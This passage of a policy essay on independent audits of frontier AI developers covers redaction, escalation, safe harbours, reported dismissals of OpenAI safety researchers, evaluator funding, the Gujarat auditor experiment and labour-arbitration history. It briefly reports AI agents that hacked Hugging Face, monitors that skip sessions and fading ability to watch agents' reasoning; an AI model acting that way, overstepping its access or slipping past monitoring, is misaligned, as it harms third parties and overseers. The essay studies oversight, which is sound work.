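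A developer can also cite secrecy to withhold information before there is anything to redact. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) If the developer in the invented case had withheld the selection rule from the start, the evaluator might never have thought to attack the sessions that the monitor skips. A narrow redaction rule is therefore of limited use without good rules on access.

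Under the narrow rule, the developer might still argue that publishing even the miss rate would invite attacks, which is plausible until it fixes the flaw. Security researchers often handle this risk by delaying publication. In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details of a software flaw confidential until it authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Because this is an aim rather than a deadline, a company that is slow to fix a flaw can also be slow to authorise publication. An audit agreement could instead set a date after which the evaluator may publish, even if the flaw remains.

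The parties may also disagree about whether a passage reveals a trade secret. The developer has an interest in the answer, and the evaluator may not know what rivals have already worked out. A neutral person who reads the full text could decide within days. Until then, the report could appear with the passage removed and the gap marked as disputed.

### Publication and follow-up

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators who work continuously at a developer publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Each report would set out the scope, findings, evidence and limitations, along with any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. A fixed schedule makes a missing report easy to notice. Detailed reports take more work and carry a greater risk of exposing weaknesses or secrets, but summaries give the evaluator and developer more to argue about because they have to choose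 what to leave out. In Charnock and colleagues' example, a developer might press the evaluator to omit a near miss that revealed an important weakness.

Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted or summarised report while giving the full text to the developer's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Sharing the full text matters most for models that a company uses only internally. According to thezvi, Transluce may not publish its results about such models from its six-week assessment at OpenAI. If OpenAI's board doesn't read those results either, only the company's management will be able to act on them.

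After publication, the developer should announce which recommendations it accepts, who is responsible for them and when the work will be done, and should explain any refusals. OpenAI did something similar after METR reviewed how it had tested the dangerous capabilities of gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. According to METR (2025), OpenAI told it which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. By its own count, OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17, but METR believed that it had at least partly addressed all six that METR had marked as highly urgent. One of the six was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test whose earlier version had overestimated what models could do. OpenAI's response should therefore be judged by which recommendations it adopted as well as how many.

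METR could check some of these changes in a paper OpenAI published. Fixes to internal systems are harder to confirm from outside. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend deadlines for fixes and later check whether the developer has made them.

### Escalation

Some problems are too urgent to wait for a report. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix the subagent bug that METR found. An evaluator needs to know what to do if a company is less cooperative.

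Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators escalate concerns in stages. The evaluator would first report to a senior employee formally accountable for the response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If the concern is especially serious or remains unresolved, it would go to an oversight body such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

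Reporting problems in stages is fair to the developer, which normally gets a chance to act before outsiders hear of a problem, and to the public, because the people responsible for a flaw cannot hide it by ignoring the evaluator. However, companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them to the government. Charnock and colleagues accept that reporting to the government, the last stage, may be difficult to establish while audits are voluntary.

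They also leave open what should trigger each stage. Without a clear trigger, an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to decide that a problem can wait. An agreement could specify, for example, that a serious flaw goes to the board automatically if the developer has not contained it within 14 days. After a short visit ends, the evaluator may have no way to know whether the developer has acted, so the agreement could also require the developer to show evidence of the repair before the deadline.

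### Safe harbour for outside researchers

The main purpose of a safe harbour clause in an audit agreement is to stop evaluators from narrowing their tests or softening their conclusions because they fear a lawsuit.

Researchers without an agreement need protection too. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for legal and technical safe harbours, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal reprisals and from losing their accounts. Researchers risk losing their accounts because testing whether a model will help to build a weapon means sending the kind of request that gets users banned.

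Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to introduce safe harbours, but only for evaluators who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which protecting the evaluator would leave someone who is harmed with nobody to hold responsible.

In its vulnerability policy, for example, OpenAI treats research that follows the policy as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and promises not to sue over accidental violations made in good faith. In return, researchers have to stay within scope and stop testing if they come across other people's data or the company's secrets. The promise does not cover anyone who threatens to publish.

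These conditions suit a hunt for software bugs better than an audit. Bug hunters let the company decide when to publish, but an audit is supposed to inform the public even when the company would rather wait. A company can also make promises only on its own behalf, so if a test accidentally reaches another firm's computers, that firm can still sue.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A safe harbour protects researchers but not the developer's employees who answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues also want to protect whistleblowing evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own employer, but they say much less about protecting the developer's staff, a gap that became important in October 2026.

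On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people. *The Wall Street Journal* identified them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and that two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

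Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company said it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

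OpenAI disputed this. It said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", called their conduct a significant breach of trust, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but did not make clear whether it had told the three what else they had done. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published, including continued work with such evaluators.

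The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI's quoted statements do not identify the information involved, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was a breach or how serious it was. Both accounts could also be partly true, because an employee can break a company rule by giving an evaluator useful evidence.

Whatever the real reason, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Wang wrote that anyone still at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

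A fair procedure would settle in advance what employees may share with auditors. The audit agreement could list what designated staff may discuss and name someone who can quickly approve doubtful requests. If a company accuses an employee of breaking these rules, it should put the specific allegation in writing and give the employee time to answer. Ideally, someone outside the audited team would decide the case. Developers expect much the same treatment when an evaluator criticises them. Clear rules would also help the company, since it could punish a real leak without appearing to punish cooperation with the audit.

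The list of approved employees and the attestation rule in OpenAI's November terms with Apollo draw a clearer line by giving the company more control over what evaluators hear and publish. According to thezvi, all three former employees criticised the new arrangements because they thought the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it didn't want outsiders to see.

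## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Rules about drafts and redactions protect an evaluator only while the audit lasts. If the developer dislikes the report, it can hire someone else for the next audit. A developer that selects, pays and can replace its evaluator can therefore influence an audit's scope and tone without breaching the contract.

### How the choice affects the findings

Suppose a developer knows that its monitoring of internal AI agents is weak, and three evaluators offer to audit it. Two want to test the monitoring, but the third proposes to test only the public model, so the developer picks the third. The evaluator works carefully and truthfully reports that it found no serious problems. Desai warns that customers may mistake such a report for an endorsement of the whole system. She would also question a firm's objectivity if it had helped design the controls it was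 testing.

Influence on tone is harder to observe, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its wording even if the developer says nothing. An evaluator who is unsure whether to call a flaw "serious" or "moderate" knows that "moderate" makes another invitation more likely, and may sincerely conclude that it is the right word.

Other industries have had the same problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. For Jefferson Public Radio, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the problem to bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

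An AI evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money, because it still needs the developer to let it in.

### Who pays now

Evaluators get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from developers. METR relies on donors. It announced about $17 million from a collaborative funding initiative in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). On 14 August 2026, it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. METR says on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

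METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free model access, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the entire cost of an AAL-1 audit. With its new funding, METR could probably pay for such use itself, but it would still have needed OpenAI to raise the rate limit for this investigation.

OpenAI asked for METR's investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in its own report that it also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for imposing restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation".

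Koivula and Tlaie called donor funding unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's $71 million has eased the shortage for one organisation. Donors may also have strong views about AI risk, and a developer could reasonably ask whether they would stop funding an evaluator that repeatedly found low risks.

For-profit evaluators, such as Accenture and Schellman, which is Desai's firm, need customers. Accountants are entering the market too. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the company AIUC that combines a standard review of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. For-profit firms can grow with demand in a way that a charity may not, but they have more to lose from an unhappy client, especially if they hope to sell it other services.

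### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 then) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant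 cost an estimated 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 of them under a new system, while 240 stayed with the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
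3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants that were still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants combined.

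| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85 per cent | 67 per cent |
| According to the backchecks | 56 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Duflo and colleagues treat the difference as the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant. The new system reduced that share by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, the false readings tended to cluster just below the limit, where they looked plausible enough to attract little attention. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent.

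In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. These firms reported more truthfully under the system in which the plant could not choose or pay them and someone might check their readings, so the improvement was not simply a result of honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

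Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Assigned auditors who are badly paid still cannot afford to take the readings. If the plant still chooses its auditor, the incentive from backchecks has to outweigh the business auditors gain from a reputation for leniency.

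### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. No published evidence suggests that AI evaluators invent results, as many of the Gujarat auditors apparently did, so nobody should expect a new payment system to remove 80 per cent of the errors in AI audits. But in Gujarat, certificates, a limit on repeat work and the threat of expulsion did little while the plant chose and paid the auditor and almost nobody checked the readings, and that more general lesson does seem to apply to AI audits.

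Backchecks would be harder to copy in AI audits. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number. Many findings in an AI audit are judgements, such as METR's agreement that the risk of sabotage was very low, and two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about them, so paying evaluators for agreeing with a backcheck might reward conformity. But another evaluator could rerun a sample of the tests or read a random selection of the same logs. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 suggesting that developers give access to several evaluation groups, which would make such comparisons possible.

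Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same standard measurements at hundreds of plants. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and evaluators specialise, so a random draw might send biologists to examine a company's monitoring of its AI agents.

The Gujarat regulator also had power over the plants. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of those in the sample. An accurate report gave a plant a reason to clean up because the regulator might act on it. Most findings about AI developers have no comparable consequence. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could face closure for not submitting an audit, about 30 per cent submitted none in a given year, and the new system made no significant difference to that share. Better appointment rules therefore improve the audits that take place but don't make anyone agree to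 be audited.

### The developers' case for choosing

Developers have three serious reasons to want control over who comes in.

One concern is security, because an evaluator that works for several rival developers holds secrets from all of them and is therefore an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026, and that others later probed its public-facing systems. The key worked only for publicly available models, and after an investigation with security consultants, METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. A developer could still fairly insist on examining an evaluator's defences before giving it anything more valuable.

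Expertise is scarce too. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. A developer may know better than an outside official which of these people can understand its systems.

Choosing an evaluator directly is also fast. The Hugging Face investigators started work at OpenAI on the day METR and the company agreed on the scope. A public body that had to advertise the job and compare bids might have taken months, while staff forgot details.

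Voluntary choice may also bring more cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

These are good arguments for letting developers object to an unsuitable evaluator, but weaker ones for letting them pick any evaluator they like. An independent body could vet evaluators' security and skills in advance and keep a list of those ready to start within a day or two. A developer could then reject an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a recent breach or work for a close rival, but could not choose the replacement.

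### Rules that leave the choice with the developer

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins, and AEF-1 already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Readers who learn that an evaluator earns 40 per cent of its income from the company it is auditing can be more sceptical of its report, but they cannot tell how sceptical to be or which findings, if any, it softened.

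A cap on the share of income an evaluator can earn from any one client would reduce its financial dependence on that client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often become concerned when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but they doubt that those thresholds would suit AI because there are so few clients. An evaluator that worked only for five frontier developers, in equal shares, would earn 20 per cent of its income from each. It could stay under the cap by taking on other work, though some of that work might create other conflicts of interest.

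Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between developers and evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to work at a company next year may not want to embarrass it now, and a former employee may be judging her own old decisions. But a long wait would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are built. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. They would bar lead evaluators from directly holding shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares quickly, so a stricter rule could exclude them from audits for years.

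Koivula and Tlaie propose rotation, which would replace the evaluator after a fixed period, following the rules for companies listed in the United Kingdom. This limits how close the evaluator and developer can become, but it also loses the knowledge an evaluator builds up. METR, for example, learned of the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey only when it returned to the same evidence. Rotation also didn't remove the incentive to be lenient in Gujarat, which had a three-year limit. The departing auditor would lose the client anyway, but the plant chose the replacement, so every auditor still had a reason to be known as lenient.

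Licensing, the idea behind the IVO proposals, can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence may deter dishonest ones. AI Frontiers objects that licensed bodies would still compete for developers' business and so have a financial reason not to be too strict. Certification failed in much this way in Gujarat, where the regulator could withdraw auditors' certificates but thought their reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. To do better, a licensing body would have to inspect the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" with that power, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

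### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. Even $10 million would pay for at least 16 AAL-1 audits at the top of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate.

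The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would help start the fund, but an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. They would be kept separate partly because competitors can run into antitrust problems when they pool resources. The fund would set entry requirements for evaluators, such as experience and good security, and there would be a protected channel for reporting interference. Siegel-Singh favours a pool that governments also pay into, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment.

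Of the proposals for AI, this is the closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, though it would need fixed fees and regular rechecks to match it. It stops developers from paying evaluators directly, but its main weakness is that it doesn't guarantee evaluators access. A developer could pay its share and then refuse to admit the evaluator that the fund selected, or admit it on poor terms. If contributions were voluntary, a company could also stop paying after a bad report. A law could fix both problems, but then the industry could no longer set up the fund by itself.

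A large fund might also become the only important customer. Evaluators would then have a strong reason to please the fund's managers rather than any one developer, and the managers' mistakes would affect every audit. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies and pools run by regulators among the alternatives to payment by the developer. They do not yet recommend any of these because there is so little evidence, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Their standard for AAL-3 already requires the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

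### Insurance

Insurers have long combined inspection with financial risk. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to this association.

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, proposes mandatory liability insurance in place of evaluators that developers hire. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital, so it would have a reason to send in demanding evaluators and to charge more, or refuse cover, if they found weak safeguards. The developer might still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money when something went wrong.

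This works best for accidents that are fairly common and not too large. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover. An accident that causes $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion, so the insurer has little reason to pay for research into which is more likely. The catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers most would cause damage above the insured limit, where the insurer has no further financial incentive. They are also rare or unprecedented, so insurers lack the claims history they normally use to set prices. Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike the more local risks of the car industry. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

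Insurers also pay only when the developer would otherwise have to, so they can ignore the danger if victims cannot win in court. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clear liability laws in place before anyone relies on insurers to encourage rigorous assessments.

### Random and joint appointment

Random appointment does the most to remove the developer's influence, because an evaluator that nobody chooses cannot win future work by being lenient. A practical version would draw from a vetted list for each subject and let the developer object for cause. Specialists are so few, though, that the draw might be between one or two names, and in a narrow field such as biological weapons it might amount to little more than taking turns.

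Under joint appointment, the developer and another party would have to agree on the evaluator. Labour arbitration uses this method, which works even if the union and the employer don't trust each other. They choose the arbitrator together, so unions would soon stop accepting one who always favoured employers.

An audit has no obvious equivalent of the union. The people whom a dangerous model might harm are scattered, mostly unaware of the audit and unable to veto an evaluator. A regulator, an insurer or the managers of a common fund could choose on their behalf, but each has interests of its own. Whoever filled the union's role would also need to follow evaluators' work closely enough to know which ones to refuse. A union can read an arbitrator's past awards before agreeing to her, but much of what AI evaluators have written is still confidential.

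## How did labour arbitrators develop common procedures?

Grievance arbitration is the usual last step when an American union and employer disagree about what their collective agreement means. A worker or the union files a complaint, called a grievance, and representatives of the two sides discuss it at successively higher levels. If they still disagree, an arbitrator they have chosen together hears the case and issues an award, which both sides have promised in advance to accept. Some large companies keep one arbitrator, often called an umpire, for as long as both sides are satisfied, but most agreements provide for a new appointment in each case.

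The agreements rarely specify how the arbitrator should run the case. Arbitrators working separately for different companies and unions still came to handle dismissals in broadly similar ways.

### What the contract leaves out

In July 1945 the Boston office of the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled wartime labour disputes, adopted a standard arbitration clause (reprinted in Nolan and Abrams, *American Labor Arbitration*, 1983). Either side had ten days to take an unresolved grievance to arbitration. If they could not agree on an arbitrator within five days, either could ask the Board to name one. They shared the cost equally, and the award was final and binding. The arbitrator could decide only grievances about the application or interpretation of the agreement, and had to settle any dispute over whether a grievance qualified before deciding the grievance itself.

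The clause contains nothing about witnesses, documents, who speaks first, who has to prove what, how strong the proof must be or whether the arbitrator has to give reasons.

Harry Shulman, dean of Yale Law School and for many years the umpire at Ford, attributed such gaps to the pressure to finish negotiations, as well as to limited time and foresight (*Reason, Contract, and Law in Labor Relations*, 1955). Negotiators settle on a phrase that both sides accept, even if each reads it differently. A negotiator who notices the ambiguity may keep quiet, because raising it could prevent a deal or lead to a clearer clause that favours the other side.

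Some of the vagueness is deliberate. In a layoff, saving one worker's job means another worker loses theirs, so unions prefer a mechanical rule, usually seniority, to making anyone choose. Discipline is different because the union can defend a worker without hurting anyone else, and a precise rule would limit its room to argue about the worker's record and circumstances. Most agreements therefore do little more than recognise the employer's power to discipline "for cause" and the union's right to challenge it.

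An arbitrator can't avoid filling gaps in an agreement by declining to rule. Shulman gives the example of an agreement that doesn't say whether workers must accept overtime. A worker refuses overtime, and the company suspends him. If the arbitrator declares the matter outside her authority, the suspension stands, so she has in effect decided for the employer.

The disputes varied greatly in size. As umpire, Shulman decided both one worker's claim for fifteen minutes' pay and a claim by more than 60,000 workers for a paid lunch period, which would have cost the company seven to eight million dollars a year.

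### The War Labor Board

By 1941, two-thirds or more of American collective agreements already provided for arbitration. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, union and business leaders agreed that there should be no strikes or lockouts during the war, and in January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Labor Board to settle disputes that bargaining could not. It had four members each from labour, management and the public. Unions that had promised not to strike needed another way to press their grievances, and the Board preferred the parties to appoint their own arbitrators.

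At first the Board only encouraged arbitration. In October 1942 it recommended that Chrysler and the United Auto Workers give "earnest consideration" to having an umpire, and in August 1943 it ordered them to accept arbitration as the final step for all grievances. Ford needed less persuasion. Nolan and Abrams reproduce a union negotiator's memory of the day the two sides went to sign their 1942 contract. Harry Bennett, who ran Ford's labour relations, heard that the union had failed to get an umpire and asked, "What the hell is an Umpire? Is this a ball game or something?" After someone explained, he told his negotiators to give the union one, so the two sides are unlikely to have settled how an umpire should treat evidence.

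The Board treated grievance arbitration as a form of judging, in which the arbitrator decides on the evidence presented at a hearing and may not rewrite the contract, although some umpires acted more like mediators. The Board also refused to reconsider the merits of most awards. In *Smith & Wesson* (1943), it upheld an award that the company was challenging in a state court, because it found no fraud, misconduct or comparable fault. It examined wage awards more closely, since it was also responsible for holding wages down.

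The Board published its decisions, and later arbitrators could hardly ignore them because many were the first recorded rulings on their subject. By one count, the national and regional boards decided 21,000 disputes, and in 1942 the Board began recruiting about a thousand part-time appointees to mediate, find facts and arbitrate. Many people who learned the work at the boards became private arbitrators after 1945.

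Historians disagree about how much credit the Board deserves for the spread of arbitration clauses. In one set of figures, the share of agreements with such clauses rose from 62 per cent before the war to 73 per cent in 1944. In another, it rose from 76 to 85 per cent by the immediate post-war years. Nolan and Abrams consider the Board's effect notable but not overwhelming, and cite research that gives more weight to the no-strike pledge. The share kept growing after the Board ended, reaching 97 per cent in a 1983 survey. The Board probably had more influence on procedure than these figures suggest, because it gave post-war arbitrators a common model and a body of decisions to start from.

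### What "just cause" came to require

Most collective agreements allow an employer to discipline or dismiss a worker only for "just cause", "proper cause" or simply "cause". Arbitrators seldom distinguish between these terms, and few agreements define them.

*Arbitral Discretion* (Dunsford, 1989) reports that the early proceedings of the National Academy of Arbitrators, the profession's main association, contain no formal discussion of what "just cause" means. Dunsford, a law professor and past president of the Academy, writes that the first arbitrators simply started deciding cases. In 1947 one of them, Harry Platt, wrote that no standards gave a conclusive answer. He thought the best an arbitrator could do was to ask what reasonable people who knew industrial life would have done.

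A hypothetical case shows how arbitrators interpreted "just cause". A warehouse dismisses a packer with eleven years' service for sleeping on shift, and the union takes the case to arbitration. The contract's only rule on dismissal is that it requires just cause.

The company has to prove that he was asleep, even though the union brought the complaint and courts normally expect the complaining side to prove its case. Shulman notes that collective agreements rarely mention the burden of proof. The company bears it because it made the accusation and knows why it acted. Bruce Miller, a lawyer quoted in a reply to Dunsford, gave another reason, that the employer arrives with "substantial psychological momentum" because it has already dismissed the worker and the arbitrator would have to undo that. *Just Cause*, training slides from the Montana Department of Labor and Industry, still teaches that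 the burden is on the employer.

The arbitrator will also ask whether the packer knew that sleeping could cost him his job. An employer cannot fairly enforce a rule that it never told workers about. It doesn't have to warn them in writing against theft or coming to work drunk, since any worker knows those are serious offences. But if supervisors at this warehouse have ignored naps for years, the company should not dismiss anyone for napping until it has announced that it will now enforce the rule.

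Before deciding, the company should have investigated and heard the packer's side. The company nurse might have given him tablets that made him drowsy, for example. A manager who learned this on the day might never have dismissed him, but by the hearing four months later the manager has a decision to defend. Arbitrators agree that investigating first is good practice, but disagree about what should happen if the employer doesn't.

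The company also has to treat like cases alike. If another packer got a three-day suspension for the same thing last month, the company must explain the difference. *Disparate Treatment in Labor Arbitration* (Dell'Omo and Jones, 1990) traces this requirement to the earliest days of labour arbitration. Unions had often persuaded Shulman to reduce a penalty because of a worker's long service. Then two workers committed the same offence together, the company punished one more heavily, and the union protested. Shulman had to convince the union and its members that if long service could reduce a penalty, workers who committed the same offence would sometimes receive different punishments, even when they were treated equally.

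Finally, the penalty has to fit the offence and the worker's record. For a first offence after eleven years, many arbitrators would expect a warning or a suspension, which gives the packer a chance to improve. They might reinstate him without back pay for the months he was out.

*A study of reversal determinants in discipline and discharge arbitration awards* (1996) identifies five main reasons that arbitrators gave for overturning discipline: too little evidence, mitigating circumstances, arbitrary or unequal treatment, badly administered rules, and procedural errors that harmed the worker's rights. The wording of the last reason suggests that a procedural error counted only if it did some harm.

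### Daugherty's seven tests

Carroll Daugherty, an economist at Northwestern University who had also worked for the War Labor Board, tried to turn just cause into a checklist. Writers often cite his award in *Enterprise Wire* (1966) for it, but Dunsford traces the first published version to *Grief Bros. Cooperage* (1964) and the final one to *Whirlpool* (1972). In substance, the questions in the final version are:

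1. Did the company warn the employee of the likely consequences of the conduct?
2. Was the rule or order reasonably related to the orderly, efficient and safe operation of the business, and to what the company could properly expect of the employee?
3. Before punishing the employee, did the company try to find out whether he or she had broken the rule?
4. Was the investigation fair and objective?
5. Did the investigation produce substantial and compelling evidence of guilt?
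6. Had the company applied its rules and penalties evenly to all employees?
7. Was the penalty reasonably related to the seriousness of the offence and to the employee's record?

A "no" to any one question normally means that the company lacked just cause. Daugherty allowed that a strong "yes" to some questions could outweigh a weak "no" to others, and warned that no formula could replace human judgement. He also claimed that the questions only summarised a "common law" that arbitrators had already developed.

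In *Grief Bros.*, a foreman saw that a machine operator had damaged two metal lids by hitting them too hard with a mallet while closing fibre drums. He then watched the operator kick a drum and dismissed him on the spot. The operator had already received several oral warnings and two suspensions. The foreman later manhandled him during an argument in the office. Daugherty accepted that the operator's record would otherwise have justified dismissal, but reinstated him without back pay because nobody had investigated first. Daugherty compared the result to letting a guilty gangster go free on a technicality to protect innocent people from arbitrary punishment.

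### Dunsford's objections

Dunsford accepted most of the seven tests, agreeing that employers should give notice, have sensible rules, apply them evenly and keep penalties in proportion. He objected mainly to the three about the company's investigation, which have nothing to do with whether the worker deserved to lose his job.

Dunsford argued that Daugherty had misreported what other arbitrators did. Those arbitrators differed radically over whether a poor investigation should cancel the punishment, and many first asked whether it had harmed the worker. Dunsford also thought the remedy in *Grief Bros.* was odd. Daugherty held that the company could not punish the man without investigating, but denied him back pay, which amounted to a four-month suspension.

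The emphasis on investigation came from Daugherty's earlier work as a referee for the National Railroad Adjustment Board, where he heard no witnesses. Representatives argued before him about facts established by the railroad's own inquiry, so that inquiry was the worker's only real hearing. He used an early form of the tests in a 1958 railroad award. In most other industries, arbitrators hear the witnesses and find the facts afresh, so they can often make up for a poor investigation. Daugherty still described the arbitrator as a kind of appeal court that reviews the employer's "trial" and should override the employer's judgement only if the employer has abused its discretion. Dunsford believed that most arbitrators outside the railroads would find this peculiar.

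His last objection was that an arbitrator who arrives with seven questions may spend the day on matters that neither side has raised. He argued that the two sides know what they disagree about and that the purpose of the hearing is to let them say it.

The replies printed with Dunsford's paper show how far apart the users of arbitration were. Donald Cohen, a union lawyer, treated the tests as advice and proposed three questions of his own: whether the company followed fair procedures, whether the worker committed the offence, and whether the offence deserved the penalty. Robert Mignin, a management lawyer, thought an arbitrator should ask only whether the employer had acted in good faith or for legitimate business reasons. He found less consensus on what just cause meant than 20 or 30 years earlier. Mignin's clients would have gained from a narrower test, but Dunsford also describes sharp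 disagreement.

Meanwhile the tests had spread well beyond the arbitrators who believed in them. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, included them in a training manual, and a handbook from the American Bar Association reproduced one of Daugherty's opinions as a model. The Montana slides call the tests "once the gold standard". According to Truthout's *Time to Update the Union Handbook on Just Cause*, unions welcomed them as an easy checklist, taught them to their representatives and sometimes wrote them into contracts, although most experienced arbitrators seem to disdain them. MCO-SEIU's union guide, *Propriety of Discipline*, lists the tests but cautions that they are not "necessarily correct".

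The popularity of the tests is therefore poor evidence that arbitrators agreed with them, but the tests may still have changed practice. An employer that expects the union to ask whether it investigated has a good reason to investigate, even if the arbitrator wouldn't have insisted on it. Once most employers investigate, an employer that doesn't looks careless.

### The room the courts left

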